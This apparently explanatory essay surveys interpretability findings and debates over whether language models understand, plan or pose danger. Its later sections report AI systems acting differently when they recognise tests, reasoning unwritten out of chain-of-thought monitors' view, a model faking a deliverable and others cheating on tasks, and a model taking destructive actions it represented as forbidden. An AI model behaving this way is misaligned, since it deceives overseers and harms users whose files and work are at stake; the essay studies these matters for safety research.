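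Incomplete coverage does not invalidate a positive finding. If replacing the model's representation of "Texas" with that of "California" changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento, and the intervention passes the checks above, then the model used its representation of the state on that prompt. The unexplained parts may contain other routes to the answer, such as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the finding doesn't show how much that representation usually contributes. But on the mechanism reading, "it just predicts the next word" means that a model contains nothing except surface statistics, and one sound exception is enough to refute that claim.

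Claims about the whole model need much more evidence than claims about single prompts. If researchers don't find a planned word in a poem, Claude may still have planned one that the tools missed. A few well-explained prompts also don't show that Claude always plans, that it has an accurate model of the world in general, or that it never does something its developers would want to know about.

### The dispute over readable neurons

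In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that researchers can read much more of a network than they had thought. They had turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders largely because of superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata helped produce the early evidence for superposition while at OpenAI, and he now thinks that he and others misread that evidence.

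The best-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now believes it responded to a V shape common to both. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the same network had seemed interpretable. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of them were interpretable after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data.

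Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of a language model's neuron separately and calls each a pole. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. He warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. One neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also seemed to have unrelated jobs, but on closer inspection it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The researchers' tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text.

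An interpretability tool can hide structure that the model uses or show structure that it doesn't. A determined reader can also find a common theme in almost any list of examples, so tests like those of Tigges and colleagues matter more than the themes.

MIT Technology Review collected several replies, which Newsroom America summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) described this more dramatically, with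 Nanda disputing the claim and "splitting the field".

The figures of 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Cammarata estimates what share of neurons have a function that someone can name. Hilton's figure is for how much of the model's workings anyone understands, and those workings also depend on how huge numbers of neurons act together. Similarly, someone could know the job title of every employee in a large company and still not know how the company reached a particular decision. Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

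Later evidence supports part of his case. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. Recalling a fact usually involved many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they studied for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

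That loss figure came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold, so an explanation of one prediction may have to cover far more neurons in a larger model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that no one outside the companies knows whether the methods work on closed models with unpublished designs.

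If Cammarata is right, researchers could check results like the rabbit finding in the model's own neurons, without first building a more readable copy. That would remove one way for a tool to add structure, but researchers would still face the problems of choosing examples and naming what they find.

### Why two teams gave up on complete explanations

In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said he had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. A more modest aim would be to identify 90 per cent of the concepts a model uses 90 per cent of the time, and rely on other safety methods for the rest.

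That December, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach" and that researchers can easily fool themselves. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce a model's activations. But nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error implied about the model. They learned more from tests that the autoencoders could fail. For example, they had predicted that probes built from autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false.

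The team now prefers tasks with a measurable result and a clear link to safety. Its main example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero because the model recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods. One commenter objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton could not have said in advance how his discoveries would be useful.

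Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later, but Lindsey's explanation begins with urgent needs rather than disappointing tools. Newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were representing when they acted.

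Neither change is a reason to reject the earlier findings. The DeepMind team still sees "genuine partial progress" in the field. But both teams have stopped treating a complete account of a model as their main goal, so it would be misleading to describe the Othello board or the rabbit as part of a nearly complete account.

### Which findings hold up best?

The findings differ widely in how well they answer these objections. The ranking below reflects the strength of the evidence that a model uses the structure, regardless of how interesting the structure is. It gives the most weight to interventions with specific predicted results, then to comparisons with simpler explanations, the number of cases, and replication by other groups.

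| Finding, strongest first | Best evidence that the model uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Othello board | Changed boards, including impossible ones, led to the right legal moves | A small network trained on one game |
| Chess board | Deleting a piece stopped most attempts to move it | The deletion also blurred similar pieces |
| Character counts in Claude | Removing the count damaged line breaks and little else | Work on open models found different details |
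| Unstated middle steps in Claude | Swaps gave the predicted answer to up to 70 per cent of 50 questions | All the tests came from one company |
| Rhyme planning in Claude | Injected words ended the line in 70 per cent of 25 poems | Only one couplet has a detailed account |
| Rhyme planning in smaller open models | Steering changed the rhyme in nearly all of 23 models | Studies disagree about whether earlier words prepare for it |
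| Map of the world in Llama-2 | Changing a few neurons affected predictions about dates and places | Word counts explain much of the map |

The Othello board comes first because researchers have tested each objection directly. The probes failed on an untrained network, a simple classifier could not match them, and a second group got the same effect with a much simpler intervention.

Anthropic's rhyme finding ranks lower mainly because much of the detail comes from one poem and nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on that model. The "green" test still addresses the worry about strong steering fairly well, because a model broken by steering would be unlikely to write a sensible line ending in that word.

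The map of the world ranks last in the table because the probes for it were accurate but the interventions did not test the map itself. It would rank much higher if shifting a city's position in the activations changed the model's answers about distances to match.

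## Can a critic accept the findings and still deny understanding?

A critic can accept every experiment on the Othello board and the rabbit couplet as sound and still deny that the models understand anything. The experiments tested for representations and their effects, and whether these amount to understanding is a separate question. Four arguments against understanding remain, and each needs a different answer.

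### "It is still predicting the next token"

In the first argument, the critic treats the findings as details of how a model makes its predictions. The critic assumes that everything inside a language model serves to produce probabilities for the next token, and that a system built this way does nothing but predict tokens. They conclude that the board and the rhyme are parts of a next-token predictor and are evidence of nothing more.

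The first premise is close enough to true, since Othello-GPT uses its internal board to predict moves. The problem is the words "nothing but". If they mean only that the model outputs token probabilities, the conclusion is the output reading of the slogan. That reading is true whether or not a model has an internal board, so the conclusion no longer limits what the model can do.

If "nothing but" means that the model cannot reason or plan, the conclusion does not follow. Drawing it anyway is the Redescription Fallacy, which the philosophers Millière and Buckner also warn against in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* adds that one could in principle write out a whole model as one enormous mathematical function. That description would be accurate, but it would not explain why the model gave a particular answer.

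A mathematical result also shows how little the training task rules out. According to *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), if some test can tell a model's continuations from real ones, then it is possible to lower the model's next-token loss. A made-up example shows why. Suppose 90 per cent of real proofs pass a check for arithmetic slips, but only 60 per cent of the model's proofs do. Multiply the probability of every proof that passes by 1.5 and of every proof that fails by 0.25. The probabilities still add up to 1, because 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1. The average loss on real proofs changes by

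−(0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25) ≈ −0.23

The loss on a whole proof is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the corrected model also predicts the next token better. If no such correction could improve a model, its proofs would pass the check as often as real ones do. Training may never produce such a model, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped puzzles showed, but the obstacle is then the training rather than next-token prediction itself.

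A critic who accepts the findings can still argue that the model's abilities are limited. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptic who says that language models interpolate, succeeding on cases similar to their training examples and failing on others. Experiments can test this claim. Othello-GPT predicts legal moves on boards that no game could produce, which is evidence against the claim, at least for that network. But this objection no longer depends on next-token prediction, because a network trained on any other task could have the same weakness.

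### "A board inside the network is not meaning"

Bender and Koller's octopus can predict the islanders' messages but has never been on land. Their argument assumes that knowing what a word means requires connecting it with something outside language, and that text alone cannot supply the connection. If both assumptions are right, neither the octopus nor a model trained only on text knows what the words mean. Millière and Buckner relate this to an older puzzle about trying to learn a language from a dictionary written in that language, where each definition leads only to more words.

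The interpretability findings do not refute this argument, which would apply even to an octopus with a detailed map of the islands in its head. Othello is also a poor test of it, because the moves nearly constitute the game. Two people can play a complete game without a board by calling out squares, and the list of moves determines who holds each square. A network that tracks this has captured most of what there is to know about a position. By contrast, no text about a rabbit contains or determines the animal. The Othello experiments show that a network can infer hidden facts from tokens when the tokens determine those facts, but they don't show how a word could come to refer to something outside the text.

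The argument therefore depends on its first premise, which philosophers dispute. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a theory on which a name refers through a chain of speakers back to the name's first use, so someone can refer to a person they have never met, even if most of their beliefs about that person are false. Millière and Buckner report that Mandelkern and Linzen extend this idea to language models, which got their words from people who belong to such chains.

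Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers drop this requirement. Others, such as Lederman and Mahowald, say that a model's words have meaning only because they come from human text. New names are a puzzle for this view, because if a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names part of it, no earlier text gave that name a meaning.

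Another theory ties a concept's meaning to its connections with other concepts. People understand "justice" even though they can't point to it, and "perpetual motion machine" even though no such machine exists. Text contains a lot of evidence about how concepts connect. But a critic can ask whether a model that has learned which words occur together has also learned which statements follow from which.

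Gomes and Shyam approach the premise through knowledge, arguing that existing knowledge can be evidence for new knowledge just as well as direct experience can, and that centuries of writing have put much of what people know into text. They add that removing this supposed barrier does not prove that current models know anything. A critic could answer that someone who reads about Antarctica has already felt cold and seen ice, so knowledge from books may also depend on earlier contact with the world.

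Experiments can contribute more on whether a model's representations can be mistaken. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose nerve cells respond to flies and sometimes to bees. If the response meant "whatever causes this", it could never be wrong. Many philosophers therefore say that what a state represents depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do. Next-token training selects for predicting text, which is not obviously the same as being right about the world. Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can select for being right about the world when it rewards factual accuracy, so a model would not need a camera or a body. However, the people who rate a model's answers reward what they believe is true, and they can be wrong.

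Researchers can study a model's errors to test whether it represented something wrongly. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether a probe reads the subject as plural, change the activations to "singular", and see whether the verb becomes correct. If it does, the model probably made the error because it had represented the subject wrongly. The same test could be used on Othello-GPT's rare illegal moves. If correcting the internal board also corrected the move, the network had represented the position wrongly, but if the board was already right, the network had failed to use it.

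### "Words such as 'know' and 'plan' belong to people"

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives an example in which a man called Bob and a program called BOT both answer that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob understands that a person asked him the question, and he can look at a map or accept a correction. The language model inside BOT can only calculate which words are likely to come next, even though it is natural to say that both Bob and BOT knew the answer.

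Shanahan argues that "belief" in its full sense applies only to something that can tell truth from falsehood, and that a language model on its own has nothing to check its words against. He concludes that it is misleading to say the model believes anything, though he accepts that it "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

He also considered whether training might produce internal mechanisms that justify words such as "belief". He answered that such mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the words they predict. On this view, the Othello board and the rabbit are no evidence of belief. He argued that reasoning is different because a logical rule works the same way whatever the subject. To trust a model's unaided reasoning fully, researchers would have to reverse-engineer the model and find a mechanism that follows the logic. So interpretability could show that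 a model reasons reliably, even if it could not show that the model believes its conclusions.

Grzankowski and colleagues read Shanahan as saying that language models are just next-token predictors. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejected that position and regretted some of his wording. He had written that many tasks could be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and now preferred "cast as". He had meant to ask when a word is appropriate, not to say what a model really is.

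He now set out the answer as a series of steps. The word "belief" is least appropriate for a bare model, more appropriate for a chatbot, and more so again for a system that can also process images, use tools such as web search, or act through a robot. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot cannot. By this standard, a system that searches the web and runs code ranks some way above BOT because it can check things. Access to a map would therefore count for more than an accurate internal representation of a board.

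The word "plan" is easier to defend than "believe", because researchers have said what they mean by it. Anyone who dislikes "Claude planned the rhyme" can write instead that a representation of "rabbit" at the line break led Claude to write "like" and then "rabbit", which the evidence supports just as well. The evidence does not support everything that "plan" suggests about a person, such as wanting a particular ending or being able to explain the choice. Claude gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, which is a reason not to assume it could explain how it chose the rhyme.

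"Believe" has no such substitute until people agree on what to look for. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein, who would count an internal state as belief-like only if it tracks the truth, is consistent, can be read the same way across topics, and guides the output. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes meant to detect whether a statement is true. When they added "not" to statements of the kind the probes had learned from, the probes did worse than chance. The probes had apparently learned something that only correlates with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence. The evidence from these probes is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the Othello board.

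Other philosophers think no internal evidence is needed. Cappelen and Dever argue that people are justified in saying that a chatbot answers questions, and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions. Shanahan would accept "answers" as convenient shorthand but object to treating the word as evidence of a mind. Experiments on the model's internals are unlikely to settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept all the results.

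### "Human understanding is unified"

The fourth argument comes from two philosophers who think models do have some understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding.

| Level of understanding | What the model connects | Main examples |
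|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions or images of the same thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | The link between Michael Jordan and basketball; Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A small network that learned to add on a circle |

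Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When researchers set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, Claude said it was the bridge itself. Othello-GPT belongs to the second level because it updates its record of the board as the game goes on.

For the third level, Beckmann and Queloz use a network that Neel Nanda and others trained on modular addition, in which the numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. This clock had 113 positions, so 55 + 71 = 126 wraps around to 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. It had learned to represent numbers as angles on five circles and to score each possible answer c to the sum a + b roughly as

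score(c) = the sum, over the five circles, of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is the number of times the numbers go round that circle. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. One slow circle would not be enough, because with k = 1 the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost as much as 13. On a faster circle with k = 40, for example, 14 scores only −0.61. Adding the circles together leaves 13 clearly ahead. The same procedure works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the training data.

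Beckmann and Queloz mention Claude's planning of a poem in the same part of their paper, as one of several circuits found in commercial models. The example fits the third level less well, because choosing "rabbit" early shows that Claude can prepare for a later word, but not that it has found one rule behind many facts. Beckmann and Queloz also cite Yuan and Søgaard's retest as evidence that different models represent the board in very similar ways, but its measurements did not establish that much.

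The critic argues that a model doesn't understand a subject even when it contains the right procedure. On this view, people look for a few principles that explain many facts, and they can override a shortcut that conflicts with a principle. Models, by contrast, run general procedures alongside memorised answers and shortcuts, with little central control.

Beckmann and Queloz call this combination a "motley mix", and the evidence for it is good. Othello-GPT has a rule for one end of row 4, and Claude adds by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit. Beckmann and Queloz also describe research on a model in which one circuit processed an argument's logical form correctly, but circuits that responded to its subject matter could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than a valid one about apples being fruits. When Merullo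 and others removed the weights that mattered for only a few inputs, the model they studied became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically.

The claim about people is less secure. Millière and Buckner point out that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, and that Lampinen and others found similar errors in language models. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice such errors and look for simpler explanations. They quote Einstein, who said that science aims to explain the most facts from the fewest assumptions. But science is a long collective effort with many checks, so it is a demanding standard for one model answering one question, and most people would not meet it either.

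Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. A student who knows a rule but sometimes falls for a tempting wrong answer still understands the rule, though imperfectly. Beckmann and Queloz themselves draw a more limited conclusion about trust. We can't tell from a model's right answer whether a general procedure or a shortcut produced it, so success on many questions is a weaker reason to expect success on the next one.

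Consciousness is a separate question. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), Shanahan and Beth Singler call models "surely more than 'stochastic parrots'" but find little reason to believe what the models say about being conscious.

### Which disagreements are empirical?

One way to tell whether a dispute over understanding is factual is to ask whether the two sides expect different results from any experiment. They do when they disagree about whether a model can handle cases unlike its training examples, whether errors in a game-playing model's internal representation of the board cause its illegal moves, or how often a shortcut overrides a general procedure. Researchers know how to test each of these, though the answers may differ between models and tasks.

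The dispute over the octopus thought experiment is mostly about the word "meaning". Two people could agree on every message the octopus will send and every step in its brain, and still disagree about whether it knows what the messages mean. Another probe wouldn't change either person's mind. But a critic who predicts that the octopus will fail at a particular task because it has never been on land is making an empirical claim.

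People can disagree about what reasoning is and about whether a model does it. Millière and Buckner explain that on some accounts, a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion, which a system without beliefs cannot do. On other accounts, reasoning only requires applying a general procedure that works on any subject, and researchers can look for such a procedure inside a model. Two people can therefore accept everything a study measured and still disagree about whether the model reasons.

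The choice of words still has consequences. Shanahan was concerned about how researchers speak to policymakers and the media, because someone who hears that a model "believes" its answer may assume that the model has checked it.

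## What do the findings show about capability and danger?

People who say that a language model "just predicts the next word" often also mean that nobody needs to worry about it. Written out in full, their reasoning has four steps:

1. A language model only predicts the next word.
2. So it cannot plan, or model the things its words describe.
3. So it cannot be very capable.
4. So it cannot be dangerous.

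Othello-GPT's board and Claude's planned rhymes are evidence against the second step. The work on Claude's arithmetic is also slightly relevant to the third step, because a model that computes sums can answer questions whose answers were not in its training text. None of these experiments tested whether a model can do harm.

One counterexample refutes the claim that a model cannot do something, but it doesn't show how much, how often or how reliably the model does it. The rabbit couplet, for example, gives no reason to think that Claude could plan a month's work. Refuting the second step removes one reason for thinking that models aren't capable, but it doesn't prove that they are. The third step was never a safe inference anyway, because something can be good at a task without planning, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic.

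### Does human text set a ceiling?

A common version of the third step is that a model trained to imitate people's writing can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. A newsletter essay from July 2026, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, answers with an example it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of AI. In the example, doctors keep notes on patients with a new disease they don't understand. A doctor can record a patient's fever just by reading a thermometer, but a model has to have learned something about the disease to predict the fever from the earlier notes. Predicting a text can therefore be much harder than writing it, and a perfect predictor of the notes would have learned things about the disease that the doctors didn't know.

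This is a good argument that a model's ability isn't limited to that of the people who wrote its training text. The essay also claims that as predictions improve, the network at some point "ends up encoding a world model". But training may instead get stuck on shortcuts, as it seems to have done for the Othello network that learned from championship games. And if the notes leave out whatever causes the fever, no amount of training on them will reveal it. Tests are needed to find out how far real models have got.

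### Measuring capability by behaviour

The most direct way to find out what a model can do is to give it work and check the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did this with 240 projects in fields including architecture, product design, data analysis and video games. Most came from freelance platforms, and a human professional had already completed each one, taking 28.9 hours on average. AI agents worked from the same brief and files. These agents are models running in software that lets them use tools and take many steps on their own. Human evaluators then compared the agent's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judged the agent's work at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it.

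In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. By the following summer, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of 41.3 per cent for that model, 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.1.

Better models explain only part of the rise, because the three models added after launch also ran in stronger agent software, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), says that a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The limit for each project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models.

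The way the index counts also turns modest improvements into large ones, because a single serious mistake can sink a project. Suppose that every project has 20 steps, that the agent must get all of them right, and that it succeeds at each with probability p. Then

automation rate = p²⁰

A rate of 2.5 per cent corresponds to a p of about 0.83, and 41.3 per cent to a p of about 0.96. Real projects are less tidy, and an agent can go back and fix a mistake, which is why a second agent that checks the work helps so much. But the calculation shows how an agent that often does each part of a job well can still fail at nearly every whole job, and how quickly that can change. Clients pay for finished projects, so the full rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent matters to them.

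Research results are another kind of behavioural evidence. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before its release. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, so the theorem wasn't new. Formalising it means rewriting the proof in a language that a computer can check line by line, with every step that a human reader would fill in made explicit. The model wrote all of this as tokens, and the checking program works the same way whether the tokens came from a plan, a bag of heuristics or a person.

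The models are still unreliable. Fable 5.2 failed at more than half of the freelance projects, and the index leaves out work that requires talking to people, which is a large part of many jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

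Behavioural scores can also mislead. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of the 3D model it was asked to make, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model. AI graders that the Center for AI Safety tried in place of people overstated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, caught the later GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. But more careful checking of the work can fix these problems. A finding about a model's activations would not show how many projects the model can finish.

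### What a score leaves out

A test score covers only the cases in the test, and a model that relies on shortcuts may fail on others, as the Manhattan network trained on shortest routes did after detours. If researchers could see which procedure an agent used, they could predict where it would fail. At present they can do this for small networks and a few narrow tasks. Nobody has identified the procedure Fable 5.2 uses to complete an architect's drawing, so its score of 41.3 per cent is a weak guide to how it would do on kinds of work outside the index.

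Internal evidence can also reveal an ability that a test missed. In a preliminary experiment from November 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every multiple-choice question correctly when Anthropic researchers asked plainly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when the prompt stated a harmful purpose. Steering a single feature connected with refusal restored most of the lost accuracy. The model had probably kept the knowledge, and the low score came from its training to refuse. Anyone who saw only that score would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't know the subject, which is a serious mistake when the subject is dangerous.

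### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

Many current models write out their reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is one of the main ways to catch a model doing something it shouldn't, but this works only if the reasoning that matters is in the text. In the harmless case of Claude's couplet, that reasoning was not in the text.

This has become more pressing as models have improved. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore working on monitors that read the activations directly.

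Most of the computation that a model leaves unwritten is harmless, such as planning to rhyme with "rabbit", and leaving it unwritten isn't the same as hiding it. But some of it changes how people should interpret a safety test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, their descriptions of its activations showed that it sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. They confirmed these cases with other methods. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse in tests when researchers suppressed that recognition.

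Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user had asked for. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware" at the time that the actions were transgressive, though the evidence supports this only in the sense that its activations represented the actions as forbidden. This is still useful to know, because deleting files looks the same from the outside whether a model has misunderstood its permissions or represents the deletion as forbidden and goes ahead. Developers need to give clearer instructions in the first case and change the training in the second.

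### Is a rhyme plan a step towards scheming?

In AI safety, scheming means that a model works towards a secret goal. Hanna and Ameisen cite scheming as a reason to study plans that models don't write down. Other researchers have induced scheming in models and caught it by reading the chain of thought. If a model could do the same planning in its activations, that method wouldn't detect it.

In the Qwen-3 models they studied in detail, Hanna and Ameisen observed "little complex planning". They suggest that a model learns to plan for one task at a time, starting with the tasks that lower its loss the most, so a plan for the word "accountant" isn't a small version of a general ability to plan. But planning improved with size, and the models couldn't do the harder tasks where complex planning might appear. Their results are weak evidence about a system like Mythos 5.2, which can work on a problem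 for days.

Scheming would also require much more than planning a rhyme. The model would need a goal that lasted across tasks, some representation of the people overseeing it, and a way to choose actions that served the goal without revealing it. Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit" lasted only for that line of a poem a user had requested, and Othello-GPT predicts legal moves whether or not they help win the game.

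Finding a hidden goal may require a different method from explaining a rhyme. Researchers can explain a rhyme by tracing back from one output word, but a hidden goal might affect thousands of words that each look ordinary. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting instead from a direction in the activations that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and tracing what led to it. They say few researchers have tried this.

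### Harm without long-term goals

A model doesn't need a goal of its own to cause harm, because a user can supply one. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is advanced enough for people to misuse it to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons. For that reason, it passes many questions on these subjects to less capable models.

The relevant evidence about danger is how much the model helps people, which experiments on rhymes cannot measure. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise from its biological risk tests, in which teams had 16 hours for a research task. On the task about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus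 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were only loosely relevant. The model saved people a lot of time, but on work that, so far, would probably not succeed.

Anthropic assesses misuse separately from the risk that a model causes a catastrophe through its own misaligned behaviour. In September 2026 it raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (Anthropic, 2026). It kept that rating for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees.

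The last step of the dismissal therefore fails even if the first two are correct. Computer worms have no model of the world and don't plan, but they have shut down hospitals' computer systems. An AI agent with access to a company's files can likewise do damage simply by being unreliable.

### Sceptics who don't rely on the slogan

Many people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe never use the four-step argument. The best-known group is named after *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that compares AI to earlier technologies rather than to a new kind of being. These sceptics can accept everything in the Othello and rhyme studies and still have a strong case.

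One reason to doubt the danger is that an agent that fails at most freelance projects would struggle to carry out a long, complicated plot against people trying to stop it. A model can also do something in a test long before any company gives it the access to do it for real, and companies have to consider who checks the work and who pays for the mistakes. Banks and laboratories already have safeguards against employees who make errors or act in bad faith, and many of these would also stop an AI system. These arguments don't depend on language models lacking plans or world models, so finding either one doesn't weaken them. The relevant evidence is how agents perform on long tasks, what has gone wrong in actual use, and how quickly organisations hand over control.

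Reliability is the part most exposed to progress, as the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months shows. It also offers less protection against someone who can keep trying. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. It would be useless as an employee but could still seriously threaten a computer network, where a failed attempt takes little time or effort. The same odds are much less worrying for a biological weapon, since each attempt would take materials, skill and weeks of work.

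Higher benchmark scores don't weaken the case for institutions in the same way, and people who reject the slogan can take that case seriously. The newsletter essayist sees no clear ceiling on what next-token predictors can learn, and puts the chance of doom from AI at about 9 per cent. He thinks the "normal technology" camp is far too certain but could turn out to be right.
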